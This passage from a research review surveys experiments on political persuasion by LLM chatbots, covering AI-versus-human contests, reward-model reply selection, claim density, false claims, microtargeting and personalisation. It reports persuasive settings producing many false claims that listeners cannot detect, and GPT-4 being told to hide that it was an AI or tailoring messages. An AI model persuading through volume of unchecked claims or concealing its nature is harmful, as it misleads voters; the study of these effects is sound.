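The comparison is fairer when the human can hold a conversation too. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a website that paired each participant with either an LLM or a live person, without telling them which. Each pair discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

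The researchers recruited human persuaders from four groups, three of them selected for skill or experience. The first was 132 ordinary members of an online panel. For the second, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 other people and invited the best 87 to take part. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The top prize was £1,000 for everyone except the ordinary panel members.

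| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the 275 laypeople and debaters outperformed the AI's average by more than chance would produce. But the AI's lead shrank greatly over the following months, as all the effects faded.

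Next, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their average effect rose by one point, which may be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

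The AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was held to about 55 words every 92 seconds, the estimated difference between it and the debaters was zero, with an interval of 1.7 points either way. This means the AI's advantage came from writing more text faster, not from any special insight into what persuades people.

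Much of the human disadvantage came from having to type, which limits how well the result applies to real campaigners. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep talks several times faster. Face-to-face contact may also help in other ways, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The canvassers in the study were fundraisers who had practised that work 10,000 times, but it did not involve typing arguments about public policy. Every persuader was also a stranger to the participant, unlike a friend or a trusted local activist.

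The result applies most directly to text messaging, which American campaigns already use on a huge scale. Even there, it depends on voters reading a series of 300-word replies, as paid participants did for 15 minutes.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The *Science* study is the best evidence on what makes an LLM persuasive. It tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Its design was much the same as in the later contests, and its conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

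Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in a model's initial training, and found that each tenfold increase was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had given identical further training. Among commercial models, it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

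Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text, can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that are probably the same size but differ in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimate that a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much from size alone. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the post-training made the difference.

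The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage made almost no difference. The researchers had more success with a reward model, a separate AI that they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the method lifted a version of Llama small enough for a laptop from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the selection to matter much.

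Groups with little money can therefore afford a persuasive chatbot. Companies can restrict what their own models will argue for, but they have no control over an open model on someone's laptop.

The instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight strategies. When they told it to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point.

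Chen and colleagues could not fully reproduce the advantage of facts. They used the same information prompt in both of their experiments and found no overall benefit. The prompt cut the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points with GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 11.0 with GPT-5. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the prompt hurt the GPT models is stronger than the evidence that it helped the others. Participants discussed only two American policies, so the choice of issues may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Still, a campaign can't assume that the best instructions for one model will work well for another.

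There is also little sign that newer models are rapidly becoming more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that gave the information prompt to a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. People who saw no label or warning moved 12.6 points, slightly more than the 10.6 in the *Science* study. But the experiment deliberately used issues on which people had moved a lot before, and it measured change without a neutral group.

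### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute all this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. In the *Science* study, the strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than ten otherwise. Across all the models, prompts and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

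The contests with humans fit the same pattern. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining difference between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

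This strong correlation describes averages over hundreds of conversations, which smooth out differences between listeners, so it does not mean that a campaign could tell which voters it had won over by counting claims. It also cannot show that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims by itself. A prompt that calls for facts also changes a chatbot's tone and structure, and the limit on the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as their content. Listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but they also found it less understanding and less enjoyable, by about half as much.

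The number of claims alone does not explain some of these results. The reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion to the open models but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about a seventh of the gain, so the reward model must mainly have chosen replies that were better in some other way. The coached debaters tied with the slowed AI even though they made fewer than five claims per conversation and it made about twelve. And at 0.3 points per claim, cutting 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Extra claims probably bring diminishing returns, and each claim may be more persuasive coming from a person than from an LLM.

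A more direct test is to forbid the chatbot from using facts. When Lin and colleagues did this in Canada and Poland, the gap between the opposing bots, which had been about ten points in each country, shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found much the same in *Just the Facts*, where chatbots tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. The normal chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, while one that could not use evidence or reasoned argument reduced it by 3.8.

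Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may just make an LLM worse at arguing. Their objection has some merit, because the ban in Costello and colleagues' experiment removed evidence, sources and logical rebuttals all at once. The restricted bots relied on analogies and appeals to sympathy for the people affected, and made less than one specific factual claim per conversation. The experiment shows that a chatbot persuades poorly when it makes almost no factual claims, but not that making 37 claims is more persuasive than making 20.

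In the same experiment, however, when Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to be brief, it wrote half as much and made 18 claims instead of 26, and its effect was no smaller. They could have detected only a large drop, of six or seven points, so a modest loss remains possible. But the result fits an idea, also raised by Hackenburg and colleagues, that a long list of claims works partly because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. If so, a chatbot that could select that argument would not need the others.

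Chen and colleagues' transcripts add another reason for doubt. They had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for ten kinds of argument, and found that heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's views shifted. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. But the causation may well run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to propose a petition to someone who has started to agree.

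### More persuasive chatbots make more false claims

If chatbots persuade by supplying information, it matters whether the information is true. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web access check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The more persuasive settings were less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The GPT-4o update that made the model 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them false. That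 is nearly seven false claims in a nine-minute chat, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

The researchers lean toward the view that models making more claims simply get more of them wrong, rather than that the falsehoods themselves persuade. They instructed one version of Llama to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the version told to use facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points. Better evidence is that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive, though they seem to have been no less persuasive either. In the contests with humans, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, so false claims appear to count about as much as true ones.

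Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasion. In the later contests, some LLMs were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Developers therefore have some choice over how accurate a persuasive model is, at least when they control the model.

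The errors may also be more common on one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, bots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots for their rivals, even though every bot was instructed to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. A politically biased fact-checker would produce the same pattern, so the finding depends heavily on the quality of the fact-checking.

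Listeners are poor at detecting false claims. In the contests, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to how much of what they had heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but they can also talk people into them, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

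People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an LLM. Some of the LLMs always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable LLM 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without the answers, the LLM that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, which were about physics and probability rather than politics. But voters, too, are rarely told whether a chatbot's account of a candidate's record was accurate.

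## Does tailoring messages to the individual help?

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a person based on data about them. Many fears about AI in elections involve microtargeting, because an LLM can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. In most experiments that compare tailored messages with good generic ones, the tailoring adds little or nothing. A campaign can gain more by testing many adverts and showing each broad group the one that works best on it. This needs hardly any personal data, but it takes thousands of test viewers.

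### When targeting pays

A campaign gains from microtargeting only if it has data that predict some trait of the voter and messages whose effects depend on that trait. The best message must also differ between groups, because otherwise the campaign could send everyone the same one.

Suppose half of voters are renters and half are homeowners, and a campaign has two messages, A and B. The table gives three cases. The middle columns show how many points each message moves renters and homeowners, and the last three show averages over all voters.

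| Gain from targeting | A: renters, owners | B: renters, owners | Best single message | Best message for each group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Small | 4, 3 | 3, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| None | 6, 3 | 4, 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, renters are twice as easy to persuade as homeowners, so housing is a moderator. But message A works better on both groups, so targeting messages by housing adds nothing. A campaign can therefore know which voters to contact without knowing what to say to them.

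In general, if group g makes up a share p_g of voters and message m moves that group by e_gm points, the gain from tailoring is Σ p_g max_m(e_gm) − max_m(Σ p_g e_gm). The first term gives each group its own best message, and the second gives everyone the message with the best average. This gain is never negative, but achieving all of it requires the campaign to know every effect and every voter's group. If its data put only three in four voters in the right group, targeting in the top row moves voters 4.5 points instead of 6, still well above the 3 points from the best single message. In the middle row, the gain falls from 0.25 points to about 0.06, and if the data put fewer than two in three voters in the right group, the campaign would do better to send everyone A.

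Small gains are also very hard to detect. An experiment would need about 86,000 people to reliably detect a gain of 0.25 points, under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table and with a first rating that closely predicts the second. Most studies of targeting have had a few hundred or a few thousand people.

### Cambridge Analytica and personality matching

Public worry about microtargeting comes largely from Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target adverts (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it had moved voters from one candidate to another by inferring their personalities and exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

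The firm shut down in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee concluded that targeting people's fears and prejudices to change their votes was more invasive than obviously false information, and that it contributed to a "democratic crisis". The committee was judging the practice and did not measure its effect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm's impact is hard to establish and that its claims were most likely exaggerated.

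Inferring personality from online data is feasible. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a computer model used 300 Facebook likes to judge people's personalities more accurately than their spouses could. It is less clear that an advert persuades better when it matches the viewer's personality. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known evidence, a 2017 study in which Matz and colleagues reported that matching appeals to people's psychological traits substantially changed their behaviour.

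In field tests on advertising platforms, the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees each advert, so people who see a matching advert may differ from those who see a mismatched one in ways unrelated to the match. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Clicking on an advert or buying a product is also a smaller step than changing political sides.

Simchon and colleagues also cite a review of 702 experimental tests, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between persuasion and how well a message matched its audience's motivations, so matching accounts for about 3% of the variation in persuasion. The review covers attitudes and behaviour in general, and political opinions may be harder to change.

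### Choosing among tested adverts

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured which adverts worked best on which people, rather than guessing (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, MIT News). In 2022, they showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video adverts about a policy. The adverts concerned either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or a universal basic income. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on a person with given traits.

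The researchers then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to see basic information, a randomly chosen advert, the advert that had done best overall, or the advert that the model picked for them. The important comparison is between the last two, because a competent campaign without personal data would show everyone the advert that had done best overall.

Targeting on a single trait, such as party, was as much as 70% more effective than the best overall advert. If that advert moved support by three points, targeting could move it by about five. But using two, three or four traits worked no better than using one. The advantage of targeting also varied a good deal between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control".

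This is the strongest evidence for targeting, and campaigns could use the method before LLMs existed. The method depends on the test audience as much as on the voter data. Rand notes that a company can see who bought its goods and keep adjusting its adverts, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

A campaign with money for testing may do better to look for one strong advert than to tailor adverts to individuals. Hewitt and colleagues found that some adverts are much better than others, and a better advert helps with every voter. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted the data from a study of personalised adverts. How persuasive people found the adverts varied enormously from person to person, less from advert to advert, and much less with personalisation.

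### Messages that an LLM writes for one reader

An LLM can write a new message for each person without testing it on an audience first, but it then has to predict what will persuade someone with that person's traits. Hackenburg and Margetts tested how well GPT-4 does this. In July 2023, they asked 8,587 Americans on Prolific for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited.

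Some people read a message based on one to nine of their own traits, and others read one based on false traits. A third group read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote to be as persuasive as possible without personal data, and a control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was tailoring the message or that it was an AI, because people react badly to both. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion relative to the control group.

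| Issue | Own traits | False traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the generic messages did slightly better than the tailored ones, though the difference may be due to chance. Judging by the published figures, tailored messages did between 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better than generic ones, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly better. Telling GPT-4 nine of a person's traits did not help significantly more than telling it one, and no single trait was more useful than the others.

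People aged 46 or over responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did. But age was the only one of six traits for which the researchers found a significant difference, so the result could easily be a false positive.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or reduce them to a stereotype. A message for a young Democrat could then use an argument that many young Democrats find off-putting. Another possibility is that the same argument for an alliance or a sanction works best on nearly everyone.

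Simchon and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion, describing a possible "manipulation machine". They ran four studies of British adults, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Each person rated ten political adverts for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, then filled in a questionnaire on openness to experience, a personality trait that reflects how much someone seeks out the new over the familiar. Two of the studies used real adverts from Facebook, and the other two used real adverts that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness.

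Adverts that matched the reader's personality received slightly higher ratings. For each standard deviation by which the match improved, ratings rose by 0.07 or 0.08 points for the Facebook adverts, 0.03 for ChatGPT's, and 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result was not quite significant. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They calculate that if 100,000 people saw adverts matched to their personalities, about 2,500 more would be persuaded, meaning that they would rate the advert above the middle of the scale. Nobody measured whether opinions changed, and finding an advert persuasive is only moderately related to changing one's mind (Simchon and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.41).

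The two studies also used different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues compared adverts that matched the reader with adverts that did not, and their LLM studies had no generic version. In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on NATO, messages based on people's own traits beat messages based on false ones by 4.7 points, but the generic message beat both. A researcher comparing only the first two groups would have concluded that targeting works. A poor match can make a message less persuasive, even when a good match is no more persuasive than a generic message.

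The comparison does not explain every positive result. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than its non-personalised messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this finding with the small gains in later political experiments. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the Matz study covered consumer goods and health as well as politics, and its outcomes included how persuasive a message seemed and how much people would pay or donate. Personality data may also be more useful to an LLM than demographic data, though no experiment here has compared the two on the same political question. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) again found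 that personality-targeted political adverts were more persuasive than non-targeted ones.

Outside politics, Meguellati and colleagues compared LLMs with human advertising writers. When both wrote adverts for people with a particular personality, 400 participants preferred the LLM's version 51% of the time, no better than chance. When both used broad appeals, such as authority or popularity, 800 participants preferred the LLM's version 59% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of adverts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Hackenburg and Margetts' view that the strength of LLMs is in their generic messages.

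Teeny and Matz objected that a null result with demographic data does not rule out effective personalisation by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, because they had tested only one model with one set of instructions. They thought later models or other methods might do better.

### What personal data add to a conversation

A chatbot can adapt to a voter without any prior information about them. If someone says they worry about hospital waiting times, it can talk about hospitals. Experiments comparing personalised chatbots with generic ones therefore measure only how much stored data about voters adds to what they reveal in conversation. This makes an effect of personalisation harder to detect than in a comparison of tailored and generic leaflets, because the generic chatbot can soon tailor its replies too.

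In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic message with a microtargeted message and two kinds of interactive conversation. Nearly all of these changed opinions, by 2.5 to 4 points, and also shifted support toward candidates who held the views in question. Neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. However, the study used GPT-3, and newer models did persuade better in conversation in the *Science* study.

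The most widely quoted result in favour of personalised chatbots comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 debate people. According to Meguellati and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about its opponent. This figure combines the advantage of being an AI with the advantage of having personal data. To measure the effect of the data alone, researchers have to compare the same chatbot with and without them.

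Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a large scale in the *Science* study, using three methods:

- They gave the chatbot the person's initial rating of the policy and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating and explanation, along with age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
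- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to conversations that typically moved people about nine points. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is almost certainly real, but telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added about five times as much. The result also makes it less likely that earlier studies failed to find a benefit only because they used too few traits or a crude method. These chatbots had the listener's own account of why they held their opinion, which is more relevant than anything in a voter database.

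Those conversations were all about policies, but Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment tested personalisation with candidates. The standard bots, which had each participant's ratings and written answers, produced a gap of 9.9 points in candidate preference. Among the 518 people who talked to a non-personalised version, the gap was 1.6 points smaller. The interval runs from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so personalisation could have accounted for more than half of the effect or slightly reduced it. The 1.6-point difference amounts to 0.8 points per bot, which is in line with the much more precise estimate from the *Science* study.

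The results for stated votes were similar. The non-personalised version made the gap 1.8 points smaller for Trzaskowski and 0.4 points larger for Nawrocki, but neither difference was significant.

Lin and colleagues did find one significant difference, in how likely people said they were to vote. Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking to his standard, personalised bot than after talking to Nawrocki's. This advantage disappeared with the non-personalised bots. Personal data might therefore help mobilise voters even if they do little to persuade them. But the estimated effect among Nawrocki's supporters was in the opposite direction, though not significant, so chance explains the result at least as well.

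### Chatbots that remember their users

An AI assistant may learn much more about someone from months of use than from a rating and a paragraph of explanation. It could learn which arguments that person finds convincing, which a list of demographic traits cannot show. The closest recent evidence is about relationship advice rather than politics.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile drawn from a survey about the person's life, personality and hobbies, which typically took 26 minutes. The control group's chatbot had no personal information and kept none from one day to the next.

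People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them more receptive to the chatbot. After the first conversation, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. That cannot fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalise replies may have made its advice less appealing. Willingness to take advice rose in every group over the week, and the gap between the survey group and the control group roughly halved.

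By the end, neither form of personalisation had made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its deliberately impossible suggestions in a separate task. The memory group accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

The trial could have missed effects large enough to matter in an election. The researchers designed it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, far larger than the gain from personalisation in the *Science* study. The history also covered only five days, and the chatbot was giving advice that people had agreed to seek, not arguing for a candidate. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies of personalisation may conflict because they use the information in different ways, and a chatbot that used a long history skilfully might do better than one that simply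 had a summary of it.

People seemed to reveal more to a chatbot that remembered them. The number of personal details in their messages rose over the week in every group and rose faster in the memory group, although the difference between groups in the average number of details just missed statistical significance. People did not report disclosing more, so they may not have noticed. If the pattern holds, a chatbot that remembers its users will gradually collect better data for targeting them. Chatbot companies would hold most of those data, since few campaigns could get a voter to come back five days in a row.

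## Do prior opinions and party loyalty limit the effect?

Prior opinions limit AI persuasion less than a long tradition in political psychology would suggest. In the experiments so far, people who opposed a candidate or policy became more favorable after talking to a chatbot, and their views usually shifted more than those of people who were already supporters. Part of that difference comes from the rating scales, which leave supporters little room to move up. Party loyalty probably reduces the effect in American presidential races, but the evidence is indirect.

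### Two theories of committed voters

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people process political information in ways that protect what they already believe. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave the theory its best-known form in 2006. In their account, a candidate's name brings up a feeling before the voter has thought about anything, and that feeling influences the thinking that follows. People quickly accept arguments for their own side, look for flaws in arguments for the other side, and read more of what they agree with. Someone who works hard at finding flaws may end up with more reasons for their original view. A strong argument could therefore push a committed opponent further away, an effect political scientists call backlash.

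By contrast, Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues, largely from survey experiments, that Democrats and Republicans who receive the same information move in the same direction and by similar amounts. If a message moves everyone four points, whatever their starting opinion, someone at 10 moves to 14 and someone at 80 moves to 84. They are still 70 points apart, so people who look only at that gap may conclude that the message persuaded no one.

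Both theories could be partly right, because a Trump voter can dismiss a case for Harris as weak, as Taber and Lodge would expect, and still end up slightly warmer toward her. The theories still predict different shifts. If motivated reasoning dominates, a chatbot should move opponents less than supporters, or move them in the opposite direction, but if Coppock is right, it should move both groups about equally.

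### Opponents moved most

The raw results match neither prediction, because opponents of the bot's candidate moved more than supporters. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot. Likely Harris voters moved toward Trump by 1.5 points according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, but by more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Waldron reports that opponents moved about ten points in Canada and Poland.

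The ten-point shift among the opposing candidate's supporters accounts for nearly all of the average effect in Canada. About 39% of the sample leaned toward Poilievre. If they moved ten points after talking to Carney's bot, they contributed 3.9 points of its 4.6-point average effect, so Carney's own supporters can have moved only about one point. The same calculation for Poilievre's bot implies that his supporters didn't move.

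Experiments on policies show the same pattern. Vargiu and Nai report estimates that the most persuasive setup in the *Science* study would move people by about 16 points on average and by 26 points if they initially disagreed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, people moved toward messages that argued against their own position.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some of them would have changed sides even after a neutral chat, because a person near the midpoint of the scale can easily answer 48 one time and 52 the next. This applies equally to both kinds of conversation, so it cannot explain the AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1).

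Lin and colleagues told the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that their results were "starkly inconsistent" with motivated reasoning. They argue that voters must have responded to facts that favoured the candidate they opposed, because the bots lost most of their effect when they could not use facts.

No group of opponents moved away from the bot on average, which is good evidence against backlash. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that people discount what they don't want to hear. A Trump voter who moved four points might have moved eight if they had no stake in the outcome, but we can't tell from the experiments. The bots were also unusually polite and began by acknowledging the person's views. A heated argument might provoke more resistance, but Lin and colleagues leave the effect of politeness to later research.

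### How rating scales exaggerate the difference

A voter who already rates a candidate 100 out of 100 cannot go higher. This ceiling effect can make opponents look more persuadable than supporters even when they are not.

A candidate's opponents can appear easier to persuade than supporters simply because their ratings have more room to rise. Suppose a bot is persuasive enough to raise anyone's rating of its candidate by five points, on a scale that stops at 100. Half of the candidate's supporters start at 90 and rise to 95, but the other half start at 100 and can't go higher, so supporters gain 2.5 points on average. Opponents start at 0 or 10 and all gain the full five points, so they appear twice as easy to persuade even though the bot was equally persuasive to everyone.

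Answers also drift toward the middle when people rate the same thing twice. Someone who chose 100 the first time, perhaps in a moment of enthusiasm, can only repeat that answer or give a lower one. If each side in the example drifts one point toward the middle, the opponents' gain rises from five points to six and the supporters' gain falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so a twofold difference becomes fourfold. Researchers could detect this drift with a neutral group, but Lin and colleagues did not include one in their candidate experiments.

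In Poland, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his rival after talking to the pro-Nawrocki bot that could not use facts. Its arguments may have put them off, but drift alone would have moved them in the same direction even if the arguments had no effect.

Comparing people who started with the same opinion but talked to different bots removes the drift. In the US experiment, the gap between the two bots was about 3.7 points for people who began one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, and 2.1 points for those who began one standard deviation closer to Harris. That difference is barely statistically significant. In Canada and Poland, the gap did not vary significantly with people's starting preference. Supporters of both candidates were therefore persuadable in all three countries, and by broadly similar amounts, as Coppock would predict. But the analysis assumes that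 the gap changes steadily from one end of the scale to the other, so it would miss a larger effect on people in the middle than on people at both ends.

The ceiling on agreement also complicates the comparison between AI and human persuaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who already agreed may simply have had less room to increase their agreement.

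### The Massachusetts ballot measure

Lin and colleagues largely avoided these problems in their experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. People with strong views talked either to a bot that argued against their position, so their opinions had plenty of room to move, or to the neutral bot. People without strong views talked to a bot that argued for or against legalisation. The table shows how far opinions moved on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes).

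| Starting view | People | What the researchers compared | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | Bot arguing for yes and neutral bot | 14.8 toward yes (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Not extreme | 193 | Bot arguing for yes and bot arguing for no | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Bot arguing for no and neutral bot | 5.6 toward no (2.3 to 8.9) |

The figure for people in the middle is the gap between opposing bots, so each bot moved them by half of that on average, or about 11.4 points. Strong opponents moved at least as far by this estimate, although the interval is wide. Under motivated reasoning, they should have moved less, since they had the most to defend.

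Strong supporters of the measure moved 9.3 points less than strong opponents. The sample had so few opponents that the standard error of this difference is about 4.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Other possible explanations are that supporters knew the arguments better or that the case for legalisation was easier to make.

The conversations also affected opinions on related questions. Strong opponents became 17.2 points more favourable to legal psychedelics in general and 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs as a whole, though the second result was not quite significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among people without strong views, the gap between the two bots on legalising drugs as a whole was a clearly significant 8.9 points. Opinions on cannabis did not detectably change in any group.

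These results are a poor guide to how far chatbots would move committed partisans in a presidential race. The ballot measure had no party label, and Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigns also have more effect on ballot measures than on general elections for office.

### When a changed rating changes a vote

A voter changes sides only if their rating crosses the midpoint of the scale, so the number of votes that change depends on how many people start near the middle. If everyone moves three points toward candidate A on a scale from 0 to 100, only people who started within three points of the midpoint on B's side will switch. That is 3% of voters if ratings are spread evenly, but 0.6% in a polarised electorate where perhaps 0.2% of voters are at each point near the middle.

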